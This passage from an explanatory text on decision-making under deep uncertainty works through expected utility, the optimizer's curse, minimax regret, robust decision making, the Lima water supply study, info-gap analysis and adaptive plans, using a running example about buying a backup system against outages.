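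Expected utility replaces the strict limit with a gradual scale. The analyst converts the money left at the end of each run into a utility, which rises more slowly as the amount grows, and chooses the option with the highest average utility. Suppose utility is the square root of the money left, in millions of dollars, and bankruptcy counts as zero. An organisation that starts with $7 million has an average utility of 1.995 without the system. Having $3.98 million for certain would give the same utility, so the organisation would pay up to $3.02 million for the system. If it started with $100 million, it would pay up to $2.84 million, only slightly more than the expected loss.

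So the small organisation would refuse the system at $3.5 million under this utility function, but buy it under the 5% limit. Under the square root, bankruptcy is no worse than ending up with no money. If closing down would also harm staff and customers, the organisation could give bankruptcy a utility of −2, and buying at $3.5 million would then be only just worthwhile.

### The optimizer's curse

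All these rules favour the option that looks best, which may look best partly because of an error. Suppose three ways of preventing outages would each really save $0.3 million, and the analyst's estimates of the savings are right on average but have independent errors with a standard deviation of $0.5 million. The analyst recommends the option with the highest estimate, and the highest of three draws from a standard bell curve averages 3/(2√π), or 0.85. The recommended option therefore appears to save 0.3 + 0.85 × 0.5, or about $0.72 million, on average, which is more than twice the true saving. If the errors are twice as large, it appears to save $1.15 million. More options make the problem worse, because the highest of 30 draws averages 2.04.

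Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the best option then often wins on merit. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 standard deviations on average, and it is the best option 73% of the time. The original paper reported a shortfall of only 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

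The remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average for similar projects, and to pull poor estimates further:

adjusted estimate = m + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (estimate − m)

Here m is the average true saving of similar projects, τ is the standard deviation of their true savings, and s is the standard error of the estimate. Suppose m is $0.3 million and τ is $0.5 million. A rough estimate of $1.3 million for one project, with a standard error of $1 million, shrinks to $0.5 million. A careful estimate of $0.8 million for a second project, with a standard error of $0.25 million, shrinks only to $0.7 million, so the second project is now the better choice.

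*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction of this kind for A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of a product on randomly chosen users. Companies that run many tests can estimate m and τ from the results. An organisation with only three projects can't learn much about τ from them, so it has to use other organisations' projects or its own judgement.

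### Minimax regret

If the organisation can't agree on scenario weights, it can compare the options within each scenario. An option's regret in a scenario is how much more it costs than the best option for that scenario. The minimax regret rule, associated with the statistician L. J. Savage, chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The table shows how this works for the backup system at $3.5 million.

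| | Outages halve | Outages continue as before | Outages double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of buying | $3.50 million | $3.50 million | $3.50 million |
| Expected cost of not buying | $1.41 million | $2.82 million | $5.64 million |
| Regret of buying | $2.09 million | $0.68 million | 0 |
| Regret of not buying | 0 | 0 | $2.14 million |

The largest regret is $2.09 million for buying and $2.14 million for not buying, so the rule narrowly favours buying. It would still do so if every engineer thought a doubling was only 5% likely, although not buying would then have the lower expected cost.

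Adding an option that nobody would choose can also reverse the rule's recommendation. Suppose another company offers to cover all outage losses for a fee of $1 million if outages halve, $4 million if they continue as before and $8 million if they double. The offer's largest regret is $4.5 million, so the organisation rejects it. But the offer would be the cheapest option if outages halved. This raises the largest regret of buying the backup system to $2.5 million, so under the rule, not buying it is now the better choice.

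### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, describe a method that uses regret to improve the options as well as to rank them. They worked at the RAND Corporation and developed it for "deep uncertainty", where people don't know or can't agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. They call the method robust decision making:

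1. List the options, the uncertain inputs and the outcomes that matter to the people involved.
2. Run every option through hundreds or thousands of futures, chosen to be as varied as possible, without giving them weights.
3. Pick a promising option and find the futures in which its regret is large.
4. Work out what those futures have in common. Analysts now call this scenario discovery.
5. Revise the option so that it copes better, and test it again.
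6. If some failures remain, calculate how likely they would have to be before another option became the better choice.

In step 4, a computer typically looks for a "box", a set of ranges for a few inputs that contains many of the failures and few other runs. Suppose the option is to go without the backup system, and it fails when the loss exceeds $2.5 million. One possible box is more than 4 outages averaging more than 10 hours. It contains a quarter of the runs in the outage model and 57% of the failures, and 90% of the runs inside it fail. A manager can discuss this box more easily than a list of several thousand runs.

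Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century, using a simple model of a rich North and a poor South. Their first promising policy kept emissions per unit of output from rising after 2010. They then used a computer to search for the policy's worst case from 500 random starting points. The policy failed badly when cutting pollution in the South was very expensive, because the target stayed in force even as the South's economy collapsed.

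They revised the policy by adding a "safety valve", which relaxed the target if it cost more than 1% of output a year. In a new set of 2,278 futures, the revised policy had high regret in 51. The best alternative in those 51 enforced looser targets whatever they cost. To compare the two policies, Lempert and colleagues let each failing future be φ times as likely as each of the others. The failures then have a combined probability of

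51φ / (2,227 + 51φ)

The alternative became the better choice only when φ was nearly 10, which makes the failures almost 19% likely. People who disagree about whether the failures are 2% or 10% likely can therefore still agree on the safety valve. When the team added the possibility of a sudden technological advance, φ only had to be about 5 for the alternative to be better.

### Lima's water supply

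Lima, Peru, gets about 6 millimetres of rain a year and depends on rivers from the mountains. Its water utility, SEDAPAL, was considering 14 projects, including reservoirs, tunnels and treatment plants, at a total cost of $2.7 billion. In *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector*, Kalra, Groves and colleagues (2015) tested the projects in 300 futures with different river flows and demand in 2040. They counted the supply as reliable if it met at least 90% of monthly demand 90% of the time.

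Demand was about 855 million cubic metres a year, and the utility expected 1,125 million by 2040. Without new projects, the supply became unreliable once demand passed about 920 million. Even all the projects together weren't enough in many futures with high demand or low river flow.

The most useful finding was that ten projects costing $1.83 billion gave a reliable supply in every future in which twelve costing $2.48 billion did. One of the projects the team dropped reduced the total supply in dry futures, because it drew on the same river as a more effective treatment plant. Two other projects, a water transfer and a tunnel with a treatment plant, were hard to build, but without them the supply would be reliable only if demand stayed below the forecast or river flows were favourable.

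Kalra and colleagues recommended starting with three projects costing $794 million, which they called "no-regret" because all the best combinations included them. That label seems a little too strong, because the existing system may be enough if demand stays below 920 million cubic metres and the rivers don't shrink. The study also left out ways of reducing demand, which might have been cheaper than some of the projects.

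### Info-gap analysis

Info-gap analysis, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best guess of the inputs and calculates how wrong that guess could be before an option gives an unacceptable result. The analyst defines a set U(h) of possible inputs for each size of error h. In the notation of *Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020), U(0) contains only the best guess, and the set grows as h increases. An option's robustness is the largest h for which every input in the set gives an acceptable result.

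Suppose the organisation can accept a cost of up to $7 million. The outages cost $2 million at the best guesses. If all three inputs are too low by the same fraction h, the cost is $2(1 + h)³ million, which reaches $7 million when h is 52%. Going without the backup system therefore has a robustness of 52%. Buying it for $3.5 million has unlimited robustness because the cost is fixed. But if the organisation can accept only $3 million, buying is always too expensive, and going without has a robustness of 14%. The choice depends on the acceptable cost, which the organisation may know better than any probability.

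The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich argues in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012) that info-gap analysis is unsuitable for severe uncertainty because it measures robustness only near the best guess, when the guess may be poor and the range of possibilities vast. For example, suppose the best guess is that outages average 10 hours, but they could average anything up to 40. The organisation can bear the cost up to 16 hours, and an insurance policy covers it above 18, so insurance fails only between 16 and 18 hours. A generator with enough fuel for 20 hours fails at any average above 20. Info-gap analysis ranks the generator higher because its first failure is further from the best guess, even though it fails over a range ten times as wide.

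Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the analysis isn't local, because the sets usually grow without limit, and that it doesn't assume the best guess is right, because its purpose is to find out how wrong the guess can be. The paper adds that under certain conditions, any change that makes an option more robust also makes it more likely to succeed, even if nobody knows the probability of success.

This doesn't fully answer the objection. The sets can grow without limit, but the calculation still stops at the first failure, so it would miss the insurance policy's advantage. The problem is smaller in the outage model, where the loss rises with every input and an option that has failed doesn't become acceptable again as conditions worsen. But Ben-Haim accepts that changing the best guess usually changes the decision, which is a serious drawback when little evidence supports the guess.

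The two also disagree about whether the method is new. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* calls info-gap a simple case of Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which chooses the option with the best worst case. Ben-Haim answers that maximin requires the analyst to know how large the errors could be, whereas info-gap analysis only requires the analyst to specify an acceptable result. This dispute matters less to someone choosing a method than whether the best guess is reasonably accurate.

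### Do the futures contain hidden weights?

Critics can object that choosing which futures to include weights them without anyone noticing, as does choosing which emissions scenarios to publish. In the minimax regret table, replacing the scenario in which outages halve with one in which they fall by three-quarters raises the largest regret of buying to $2.8 million. The rule then favours not buying, even though there is no new evidence about outages.

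Counting failures has the same problem. The share of futures that fail depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so the 51 failures in Lempert and colleagues' 2,278 futures don't establish a 2% probability of failure. Lempert and colleagues also treated all the failing futures as equally likely when they calculated φ, and did the same with the successful ones. In Lima, the highest demand in the 300 futures was 1,800 million cubic metres, 60% above the utility's forecast. If the highest had been 1,200 million, the same projects would have succeeded in a larger share of futures.

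Lempert and colleagues reply that the futures are tests for the options, not a sample of what will happen. They would rather include some impossible futures than miss an important one, because people can later remove any that turn out to matter but seem implausible. They accept probabilities where good evidence exists, and recommend checking how much the probabilities could change before the conclusion changed.

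This is a good defence of scenario discovery, because if an option fails whenever demand is high and rivers are low, that stays true however many such futures the analyst includes. It is a much weaker defence of arguments that rely on the number of failures, or of minimax regret, where a single extreme scenario can determine which option is chosen. Someone still has to judge whether the probability of the failures exceeds the break-even probability.

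### Plans that adapt

An organisation can also commit in stages. An adaptive plan has a first step that makes sense in most futures, a few things to watch, and a trigger for each later step. In Lima, after the first three projects, the utility was to find out whether the two difficult projects were feasible. If they were, it would build them and a further reservoir, then watch demand and river flows to decide whether it needed four more. If they weren't, it would follow a different list. In futures where no combination was enough, it would have to reduce demand or reuse wastewater.

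Choosing a good trigger is difficult when data are scarce. For example, the organisation could refuse the backup system now and reconsider if it has more than two outages in the first year. If outages occur independently, it should expect 0.87 outages in the base case and 1.75 if the rate has doubled. The trigger would detect a doubling only 26% of the time, and it would go off by mistake 6% of the time in the base case. Waiting for more than three outages in two years raises these figures to 46% and 10%, but leaves the organisation unprotected for another year.

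A trigger based on a more frequent event would work better. If there are about 20 minor faults for every outage, and they double when outages do, a trigger of more than 25 minor faults in the first year would detect a doubling about 95% of the time, with false alarms in about 3% of base cases. An engineer would need to judge whether minor faults do rise with outages.

Adaptive plans also need someone to act when the trigger is reached, and enough time for the next step to work. Buying a backup system takes much less time than building some of Lima's projects. Kalra and colleagues warned that these could take decades, so the utility might have to start them before the evidence was clear.

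### Comparing robust choices with expected-value choices

Researchers have compared several of these rules using the example of a town that pollutes a lake. Polluting is profitable, but if pollution passes an unknown threshold, the lake fills with algae and may not recover. *The Lake Problem* lists a 2003 study in which managers who maximised expected utility could cause the lake to collapse periodically because they were uncertain about the threshold.

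In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) compared maximum expected utility with the precautionary principle and three definitions of robustness. Under the first definition, a robust strategy gives up some of the best possible performance to depend less on assumptions. Under the second, it performs acceptably in a wide range of futures, and under the third, it keeps options open. All three definitions led to similar strategies. They concluded that robust strategies may be preferable when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different options.

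The conclusion is cautious, and it comes from a simple model and a team that included one of the inventors of robust decision making. Robust strategies have the advantage of losing less when the probabilities are wrong, but they can't have higher expected utility when the probabilities are correct than the strategy chosen to maximize it.

That protection can cost little. *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) defines robustness as accepting a slightly worse expected result for a much better result in the worst cases. At $3 million, the backup system would fit that definition, because it would cost $0.18 million more than the expected loss but would prevent the one loss in twenty that exceeds $7.8 million. A robust method would be more useful if the supplier also sold a smaller system or a one-year lease, because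 the organisation could then look for a cheaper way to avoid the worst losses.
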